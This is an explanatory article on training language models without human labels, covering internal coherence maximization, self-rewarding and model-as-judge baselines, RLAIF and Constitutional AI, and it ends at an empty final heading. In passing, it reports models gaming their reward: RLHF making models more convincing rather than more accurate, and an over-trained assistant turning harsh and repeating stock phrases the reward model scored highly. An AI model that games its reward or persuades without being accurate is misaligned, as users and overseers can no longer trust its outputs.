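# Self-rewarding and model-as-judge baselines for unsupervised elicitation of language models

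## Training a language model without human labels

Unsupervised elicitation means getting a language model to perform a task it is already capable of, without any task labels from outside the model. A label is a judgement attached to an example, such as "true" or "false" for a proposed solution to a maths problem, or "better" for one of two replies to a question. People ordinarily supply these labels, but in unsupervised elicitation the model produces them itself and is then trained on them as though a person had written them. The best-known method is internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Several simpler methods also turn a model's own outputs into labels or rewards, and it is an open question how much ICM's extra complexity improves results.

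### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, usually with human labels, to act as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how the two kinds of model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continued with the correct name, George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, also named Bush, but its reply was just two sentences on him and his dates in office.

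Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, on a much smaller and more selective set of examples than the original training. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the desired output for each input. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts a few labelled examples at the start of the prompt, and the model labels a new one by continuing the pattern. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a great many is called many-shot. Wen and colleagues put 160 examples in some of their prompts.

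Often there is no single right output to imitate, and it is easier to compare two replies than to write a perfect one. Developers therefore show people pairs of replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned on such comparisons until it gives any reply a single number, $r$. The usual assumption linking the numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

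$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher than its rival should thus win about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the language model. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update rule makes high-scoring replies more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. When the comparisons come from people, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

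*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons between replies, without a separate reward model or a cycle of writing and scoring. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model, and the updates are largest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs only pairs with one reply marked as preferred, and it works the same whether a person or a model chose that reply, so it is convenient for training on a model's own preferences.

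### Where human labels give out

All of these methods need somebody who can tell a good output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably label whether that code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. Poor labels can also do harm. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on erroneous human labels can leave a model worse than its base model, and that RLHF can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

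Human labels can already hold a language model back on some tasks. Wen and colleagues hired five annotators to read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the one more likely to be the man's. The annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples and only 53.8% on the training examples, barely better than chance. A base model using golden labels (the answers a benchmark treats as correct, here the bloggers' own statements of their gender) reached about 80%.

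The alternative is to use whatever signal the model can give about its own outputs. The argument for this is that training often needs to elicit an ability the model already has, not teach a new one. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to generate complicated code should already represent internally whether the code follows the user's instructions, so supervision only has to elicit that knowledge. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a good model should be aware of a misconception held by half the population but should not repeat it in half of its answers. A base model learns from text by people who hold the belief and by people who reject it, so it may be able to produce the right answer even when it gives the wrong one. Labels from the model cannot teach it something it lacks, such as a fact absent from its training data.

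The line between eliciting what a model can already do and teaching it something new is blurred in practice. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which training after the text-prediction stage only extracts potential that the base model already has. He thinks this holds for light training but not for frontier models, which now go through very large amounts of reinforcement learning. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues provide a rough measurement in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. When they enlarged the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on self-generated labels gained less, usually nothing, and some runs collapsed to near chance. They infer that the larger runs with golden labels were probably teaching the model something new.

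### Signals a model gives about its own answers

The most direct way to get a training signal without human labels is to prompt the model to grade an answer, or to choose between two, and use its judgment as the label. Another way is to have the model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. *Better, Faster* (2026) uses these majority answers in place of true ones. On several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, this gave slightly worse results than using the true answers, but still an average gain of 6.14%.

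Then there is the probability the model assigns. Canavan and colleagues end a prompt with a claim to be judged, read off the probabilities of a positive and a negative next token, such as "True" and "False", and take a truth score:

$$s = \log P(\text{True}) - \log P(\text{False})$$

A positive score favours "True", and a score further from zero means more confidence. The grade a model gives after writing a review can differ from the one its token probabilities favour before any review. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) accordingly treats self-confidence and self-rewarding as separate methods of generating labels.

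In a made-up example, a model is asked what a $40 shirt costs after its price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. The rise takes the price to $50, and 25% off $50 leaves $37.50. The model writes four solutions, and a researcher collects every signal for each.

| Solution | Working | Answer | Grade out of 5 | Solutions with this answer | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to $50, then down by $12.50 | $37.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.62 |
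| B | the two changes cancel | $40 | 2 | 2 | 0.55 |
| C | adds $10, then subtracts $10 | $40 | 2 | 2 | 0.45 |
| D | long and tidy, but forgets the rise | $30 | 4 | 1 | 0.35 |

The verdict labels D as true, since tidy working can sway a grader. Agreement labels B and C as true, because a tempting mistake tends to turn up more than once. Probability favours "True" for both A and B, which cannot both be right. Consistency repair resolves this by changing labels that contradict each other. The rule that Shrivastava and colleagues use marks as true the solution with the highest truth score and any others with the same number, and marks the rest false. (If no score is above zero, every solution is marked false.) Here, only A is marked true. On a sum this easy, a strong model would probably favour A on every signal, and with other figures, agreement or the verdict could have been right instead.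 On a hard question, nobody can check which signal is right.

ICM adds an objective called mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label in a set from all the others. If hundreds of other solutions already have labels that track correct arithmetic, the model will most easily predict "true" for A and "false" for the rest. If the other labels track what a hurried reader would accept, labeling B and C "true" may fit better. The rule that two different answers cannot both be true also allows this, since B and C give the same number. The result depends on which pattern the model can most easily extend across the set. Mutual predictability takes a lot of compute to calculate, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason ICM is confined to tasks with few possible answers, such as multiple choice.

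### Floors, ceilings and weak baselines

An accuracy of 77% is impressive or dismal depending on what else reaches it. A baseline is a method, usually a simpler one, that researchers run on the same model and data so that a new method's score has something to stand against. Zero-shot prompting of the base model is the usual floor, the accuracy one gets for almost no effort. Training on golden labels is the usual ceiling, which Burns and colleagues gloss as "everything the strong model knows." They measure how far a method climbs between the two with the performance gap recovered:

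$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Their floor was the accuracy of a weaker model that supplied the labels, but the formula works equally well with zero-shot accuracy as the floor. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on several tasks, including judging solutions to the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. On that task, zero-shot prompting of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48%, fine-tuning on golden labels scored 78.1%, and fine-tuning on ICM's labels scored 77.0%, so ICM recovered about 96% of the gap.

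ICM's search may not account for all of that 96%, because few-shot prompts with random labels also do well. Shrivastava and colleagues tested prompts whose labels were randomly assigned, half true and half false, so they contained no information about which answers were correct. Across datasets, these prompts still recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with golden labels. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. Much of the apparent elicited knowledge on these benchmarks comes from the model picking up what the task is and which words to answer with. A new method that beats zero-shot prompting by 15 points therefore adds nothing if a randomly labeled prompt does the same. It has to beat the best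 simple baseline between zero-shot prompting and golden labels, and the most important baselines are those built on a model's verdicts, votes and probabilities.

A zero-shot baseline can be too low by accident. Wen and colleagues describe their zero-shot prompt as highly optimized, but the prompts in their code ended with a stray space. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows, so a separate space before a word is rare, and the models tended to continue with numbers instead. Shrivastava and colleagues found that deleting the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random few-shot accuracy more. On the blog-author task, they measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original paper, and a golden many-shot accuracy of about 78%, compared with 80%. They are unsure why the results differ, but suspect that prompt format is part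 of the reason. The gap between zero-shot and golden many-shot accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 3, which leaves very little for any method to recover.

The accuracy from training on human labels, used as a ceiling for unsupervised methods, is not necessarily an upper limit. It is lower with 2,000 training examples than with 30,000, and it depends on the quality of the labels. In Alpaca, each training label comes from one annotator, while each test label is the majority vote of four. ICM scored 68.0% on Alpaca, compared with 65.5% for training on the human labels.

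### Label accuracy and test accuracy

A self-labelling method has two accuracies, which can be confused when results are reported. Label accuracy is the share of the model's own labels on the training examples that match the golden labels. Test accuracy is the share of new examples that the model gets right after training on its own labels or with them in its prompt.

A model's test accuracy can be higher than the accuracy of the labels it was trained on. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models consistently outperformed the weaker ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the performance gap between the two models, so it had not simply copied the weaker model's mistakes.

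Label accuracy also does not fully determine how useful a label set is. Wen and colleagues built a set of randomly perturbed labels exactly as accurate as ICM's and used each set in many-shot prompts. ICM's labels gave substantially better test accuracy every time. The researchers guess that ICM's labels lie closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors would do little harm because they fall on examples the model would have gotten wrong anyway, whereas random errors would obscure a pattern it could otherwise follow. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

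Consistency repair can raise label accuracy when the training data contain several candidate answers to each question, as in the shirt example. But at test time a method may be given only one answer to one question, with nothing to contradict it, so Shrivastava and colleagues do not apply the repair to test predictions in their main comparison.

Measuring either accuracy requires golden labels. Canavan and colleagues score every method on a held-out test set that has them, and acknowledge that real tasks beyond human ability would have none. Golden labels are also needed to track accuracy during a run. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy climbed to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. Without golden labels, they could not have detected the fall or located the peak.

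## Internal coherence maximization and the baselines it was tested against

Wen and colleagues published internal coherence maximization (ICM) in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. ICM gives a score to any set of labels for a dataset and searches for a set that scores well. They then put those labels in a long prompt or fine-tune the base model on them. They use golden labels only for the final test.

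### How a label set gets its score

The score of a labelled dataset $D$ is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is mutual predictability. To compute it, one takes each example in turn, puts all the other labelled examples in the base model's prompt, and reads off the log-probability of the label that the example currently has. The sum of these is

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

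where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label and $P_\theta$ is the base model's probability. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as "true" for both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The count covers each pair in both orders, so every contradiction costs two points. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Wen and colleagues start it at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30, going by how fast the search moves on the training data and not by any validation labels.

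A made-up example shows how the terms interact. One user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Reply A recommends a plunger, and reply B recommends mixing two cleaning products. Another user has a headache. Reply C recommends the dose on the packet, and reply D recommends twice that. The dataset is four statements: A is more harmless than B, B is more harmless than A, C is more harmless than D, and D is more harmless than C. Suppose that, within any one labelling, the base model gives each of the four labels the same probability given the other three.

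| Labels for the four statements | Probability of each label | $50 \cdot P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.89 | −23.3 | 0 | −23.3 |
| false, true, false, true | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |

Labeling all four examples "true" gives the most predictable pattern, because a model that has seen only "true" tends to continue with "true". But these labels contradict each other, and the four-point penalty puts their score just below that of the sensible labels. At a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.90, they would have scored higher. With $\alpha$ at 50, a small change in predictability can outweigh a contradiction. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing $U$ alone left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a separate step to repair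 them.

The labelling "true, false, false, true" contains no contradiction, but no single idea of harm explains it, so the other labels don't help predict any one of them. The fully reversed labelling follows a coherent rule, "which reply is more harmful". It scores lower only because the base model has learned something about what "harmless" means. For a concept the model has learned less well, a different rule could score highest.

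Mutual predictability also differs from the joint probability of the labels. Joint probability multiplies the probability of each label given only the labels before it, whereas mutual predictability also uses the labels after it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* likens mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood, a substitute for joint likelihood in statistical physics that takes less computation, and argues that the two measures roughly agree once further labels add little information. They can differ when, for example, two copies of one hard question are both labelled "true" on a guess. Each label is easy to predict from the other, so the guess barely lowers mutual predictability, but it still lowers the joint probability because the first label is scored without the second. A cluster of labels that support one another can therefore have high mutual predictability even if it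 began with a shaky guess.

### The search

Two thousand five hundred and sixty statements that can each be true or false allow $2^{2560}$ label sets, far too many to try. ICM borrows from simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it does not get stuck at the first decent solution. The steps are:

1. Label eight examples at random and repair any contradictions among them.
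2. Draw another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that could contradict a labelled one, such as another solution to the same problem, get a much higher chance of selection (100 times higher, for instance).
3. Give it the label that the base model finds most probable with all the other labelled examples in the prompt.
4. If the label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest $U$.
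5. Compare the new $U$ with the old. If the change $\Delta$ is positive, keep the new labels. Otherwise keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. Return to step 2.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls to $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$ at step $n$, which makes the search less likely to accept changes that lower $U$. The chance of accepting a change that lowers $U$ by 5 points is 61% at the first step and about 1% at step 2,560.

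Log-probabilities are never above zero, so a new label's own term cannot raise the score. At $\alpha = 50$, the term for a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by about 5 points. Adding the label raises the total score only if it makes the other labels easier to predict by enough to outweigh this loss, or if it removes contradictions. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that a large $\alpha$ gives better labels but makes the search reject many labels.

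Repair comes before the comparison in step 5 so that the algorithm has a chance to overturn old labels that conflict with a new one. Suppose three solutions share a wrong answer and are all labelled "true". A correct solution to the same problem, also labelled "true", contradicts all three, and these contradictions would greatly lower its score if the algorithm scored it before repair.

Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between labeling no examples and labeling all of them. With no labels, the model has too little context to understand the task and performs near chance. When every example started with a random label or a zero-shot prediction, the search often got stuck. Wen and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with all eight starting labels wrong. Accuracy dropped only moderately, since later steps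 can revisit early labels.

Removing the consistency rules made results moderately worse on TruthfulQA, while on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. Wen and colleagues conclude that consistency mostly guards against such collapses and that mutual predictability is the main reason ICM works. But in the comments on their forum post, a researcher supervising follow-up projects wrote that the results had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing", and another commenter, who was replicating the method, thought consistency was the larger factor.

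### The scalable variant is self-training

ICM in its prompt-based form needs every labelled example to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and it adds one label at a time. Examples from the training data of a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens. For these, Wen and colleagues replace the long prompt with fine-tuning:

1. Label the whole dataset with the base model, zero-shot, and repair contradictions.
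2. Split the data at random into several parts, or folds, keeping examples that could contradict each other in the same fold.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a model on the labels of all the other folds, and use it to relabel the fold.
4. Repair contradictions again, merge the folds and fine-tune on the merged labels. Start the next round from step 2.

Repair is simpler here too. Much as in the shirt example, it keeps the most probable label in each group of linked statements and changes the others to agree with it.

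In self-training, a model labels data, trains on those labels, and labels the data again. The scalable variant adds consistency repair to this loop. Relabelling each fold with a model trained on the others keeps the model from repeating labels it has memorized, and it approximates the condition that every label should be predictable from the rest. But the loop never computes $U$, and it has no random starting labels, no temperature and no test of whether a new label set is better than the old one. It begins with zero-shot predictions on every example, a starting point that often trapped the original search. In the pseudocode, rounds after the first also begin from a model already trained on all the labels, so the held-out fold is then not wholly unseen. Good results from this variant are evidence for self-training with repair, and only indirectly for the search.

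### Results on four tasks

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 base models. The percentages below are test accuracies. The CCS column shows results for an older unsupervised method.

| Task | Base model | Training / test examples | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | Golden or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8B | 2,560 / 2,971 | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | 2,560 / 1,000 | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
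| Alpaca | 70B | 2,048 / 933 | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

On the blog-author task, ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for golden labels. The gaps between the top methods are small. ICM's 2.5-point lead on Alpaca is about 23 test examples, and its deficit on TruthfulQA is 11. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels on TruthfulQA, which fits the idea that elicitation depends on what the model already knows.

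Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought these numbers were too good to be true. To rule out a leak of golden labels, they repeated the experiment on other datasets and ran the algorithm on a file with the labels removed. A team member also replicated the findings on a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also includes a task on which unsupervised elicitation should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, filtered so that exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and that poem was labeled the better one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, told only to judge which poem was better, did no better than chance with internal coherence maximization (ICM), because mentioning the sun isn't part of a base model's idea of a good poem. The result is also some evidence against label leakage, which would have raised accuracy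 on this task too.

### What each baseline tests

Zero-shot prompting of the base model measures how well it performs with only a task description, though the faulty prompt format that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found probably made this baseline too weak. Zero-shot prompting of the corresponding chat models tests whether ordinary training on human feedback has already elicited the ability. ICM beat the chat models by a large margin on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, but the comparison is uneven because the chat models saw one general prompt, while ICM produced about 2,000 labels for the task being tested.

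The comparison on Alpaca is human labels, which represent the supervision a developer could realistically buy. On the other tasks, golden labels serve as the ceiling.

The comparison with GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, comes closest to model-as-judge. GPT-4o supplied the training labels in place of people, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Training on its labels gave 65.2% on Alpaca, almost the same as training on human labels and 2.8 points below ICM. On the author task it gave 77.0%, against 79.7% for ICM. So ICM's labels were better than those of a capable outside judge. But GPT-4o was itself trained extensively with human labels, and its errors may differ from those of the Llama model trained on its labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well Llama would have learned from its own judgments.

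Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the best-known earlier unsupervised method. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it as a way to find truth in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. The model's parameters stay fixed. For each question, the researcher writes out two versions of the text, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and records the activations for both. Subtracting the average of each group removes the most obvious difference between them, the answer word itself. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability, then gives $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training picks the weights that minimize, on average over all questions,

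$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The right-hand term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Features other than truth can also satisfy the formula. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most salient feature left after the subtraction may not be the model's knowledge.

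CCS also cannot determine which end of its scale means "true". Wen and colleagues reported its accuracy using the better direction and the best-performing layer of the model. Both choices need golden labels, so the CCS scores in the table are biased upward. ICM still beat them by 10 points on GSM8K, 15 on Alpaca and almost 28 on TruthfulQA. Part of that gap may exist because CCS trains only a small probe, while Wen and colleagues used ICM's labels to train the whole model.

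The revised paper still lacks the baselines that would isolate the value of the search. One is to fine-tune the same base model on its own zero-shot labels for every example. The zero-shot score is not a substitute for this test, since a model can end up more accurate than the labels it trained on. The first step of the scalable variant already produces such labels, so the test would have taken little extra work. The paper also lacks self-rewarding reinforcement learning, in which the model's own grades serve as the reward, and self-training on only the labels the model is most confident in. Without these baselines, ICM's lead over zero-shot prompting could come from the search, the consistency rules, or simply training on self-made labels.

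### The equal-accuracy control

Wen and colleagues tested one rival explanation of their results, that base models may be robust to label noise on these benchmarks. If so, any moderately accurate labels would work as well as golden labels, and ICM's would have no special advantage. They therefore compared ICM's labels with randomly perturbed labels of equal accuracy, and the perturbed labels did worse every time.

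This rules out the noise explanation, at least for prompts, but does not show that ICM needs its search. Any method that relies on the model's judgement will produce label errors that follow the model's beliefs, unlike random errors. The same accuracy-matched comparison against zero-shot verdicts, or against labels from a few rounds of bootstrapping, would be a much better test of whether the search is necessary. Canavan and colleagues cite a finding that bootstrapped labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute to produce.

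### Reward models for Claude

The most ambitious test in the 2025 version used data from a commercial assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, took nearly 400,000 preference pairs from the data behind the public model and discarded the human labels. ICM, running on the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, labelled 6,000 of the pairs. The team trained a reward model on those, used it to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on all the pairs. ICM therefore supplied only about 1.5% of the labels directly, and ordinary self-training supplied the others.

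The resulting reward model beat a human-supervised one on RewardBench, a public set of reply pairs in which one reply is labeled as better. Each reward model was then used to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with reinforcement learning. The assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, as judged by Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

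The 2026 revision moved to Claude 4 Sonnet and came to a more modest conclusion. After 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning each, the unsupervised assistant matched the human-supervised one on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels are better on these more clear-cut reasoning tasks. They also report that the assistant learned faster from the unsupervised reward model, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus provided the scores this time. In both versions, an Anthropic model rather than people rated the assistants, so the scores measure agreement with Anthropic's own idea of a good reply.

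A separate experiment varied the size of the model and the amount of data. The figures are average scores on RewardBench for reward models trained on ICM's labels:

| Base model | 512 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead for Haiku but behind for Sonnet. The difference came largely from two hard sets of pairs, on chat and maths, where most reward models scored near chance and the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. On these pairs, good human labels evidently helped the stronger model more than its own labels did. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model's latent abilities and predict that the balance will shift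 as models improve.

The revision also describes the computation required differently. The 2025 version reported 2.0 to 3.9 "forward passes" per example, where a forward pass is one run of the model on one input. The 2026 version reports the same figures as "iterations", and a single iteration can require a new prediction for every example labelled so far.

### Moral judgements and group values

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions with four base models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. For three of the four, fine-tuning on these labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. Gains were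 uneven on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% zero-shot to 86% for the smaller Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On utilitarian judgements of which situation is more pleasant, the smaller Llama improved only from 52% to 60%.

The social bias test by Alizadeh and colleagues combines 38 statements on human rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims. Base models made errors on 11.97% of them, chat models on 9.85% and internal coherence maximization (ICM) on 4.1%. The claims about each right differ only in the group named, so the most mutually predictable labelling will tend to give every group the same answer, which is nearly always correct here. That makes the test unusually favourable to ICM. The study took its baselines from the original ICM paper and added fine-tuning on human labels, so its results do not show whether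 ICM does better than simpler self-labelling either.

The most careful follow-up on why ICM's labels work is by Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They wanted a model to answer as a particular group would, for example as most people in Nigeria or most Republicans in the United States. A base model labelled example questions for each group with ICM, and the matching chat model then answered new questions with those examples in its prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ICM's labels did about as well as golden ones, which came from survey majorities and similar records:

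| Dataset | What the model predicts | ICM | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | survey answers in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | survey answers by US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | preferred reply for a type of user | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | free-form answers, graded 0 to 5 by a model | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Mahbub and colleagues' control starts from ICM's labels and perturbs them at random until the new set is less coherent but equally accurate, to within half a percentage point. They average over five such perturbations. Across six models and four datasets, the control scored below ICM in 23 of 24 cases. The size of the effect is less certain. On GlobalOpinionQA, they describe a gap of roughly eight points, with the control at the zero-shot level, but their fold-by-fold results average 71.7% for ICM, 67.0% for the control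 and 63.9% for the chat model without examples. That puts the control less than five points below ICM. In one of the four folds, the two tied.

Those results also include a prompt with random labels, which scored 61.4%, below the chat model with no examples. On this dataset, unlike on Alpaca, showing the model the task format was not enough, and the content of the labels mattered. The control cannot settle whether coherence itself helps or whether ICM's labels are just closer to the model's existing predictions about each group, because randomizing the labels reduces both coherence and that closeness.

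ICM tends to work poorly when the base model has little relevant knowledge. On three of the four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples. For Nigeria, one of the countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues collected a human label for the question on which ICM was least certain in each of the four folds, fixed those labels and reran the search. Accuracy on new questions was 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random.

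## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a language model, rather than a person, compares the replies. Wen and colleagues trained their unsupervised reward model for Claude in much the same way. However, ICM chose the initial labels by searching for a coherent set, whereas an RLAIF judge labels each pair on its own. If the judge is the same base model that ICM uses, comparing the two methods measures how much the search adds.

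### How a verdict becomes a reward

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe what has become the standard pipeline. The "policy" is the model in training.

1. Collect two responses to each prompt, usually by sampling them from the policy.
2. Show the judge the prompt and both responses, ask which is better, and end with words such as "Preferred Response=".
3. Read off the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescale them to add up to one.
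4. Swap the two responses, ask again and average the results.
5. Train a reward model on the averaged preferences.
6. Run reinforcement learning on the policy with the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In a made-up example, someone posts online that a flatmate keeps eating his food and asks whether to move out. Summary A mentions the food and the question, while summary B leaves out the question. The judge's probabilities might be:

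| Order shown | "1" | "2" | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |
| B, then A | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40 |
| Average | | | 0.575 |

The judge favours whichever summary comes first, but it favours A more strongly when A is first than it favours B when B is first, so the average leans towards A. This average, a probability of 0.575 that A is better, is a soft label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model's loss on this pair is lowest when A scores $\ln(0.575/0.425) \approx 0.30$ points more than B. With a hard label, which marks A as the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the reward model towards a strong preference for A even though the judge's average preference was close to even.

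Direct RLAIF skips the reward model. The judge sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gives 0.2 to "6", 0.5 to "7" and 0.3 to "8", the score is 7.1, or about 0.36 on a linear scale from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues proposed this because a reward model learns from responses the policy wrote early on and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The drawback is that the judge has to run on every response during training. In 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* used the same kind of score, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, as a baseline for training its Qwen2.5-7B policy.

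A judge's ratings can disagree with its own comparisons. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side.

### Constitutional AI

RLAIF dates from December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They began with a chat model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts written to provoke harmful replies, then asked it to criticize each reply according to a written principle and rewrite it. They fine-tuned a base model on the rewrites and on helpful replies from the chat model to produce the starting policy.

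In the second stage, this policy wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a judge picked the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Under one principle, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The main version used a base model as the judge, which is rare in later work. The team trained one reward model on the judge's labels for 182,831 pairs and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

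Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the base model's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. They also had the judge reason in writing before answering, using the helpful chat model because it reasoned better. But the written reasoning usually committed the judge to one option, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Restricting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

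Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favoured the AI labels, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer replies that engaged with a question over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. Too much training made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases to its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The policy had learned what the reward model scored highly, and the scores no longer reflected the quality of the replies.

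### RLAIF against RLHF

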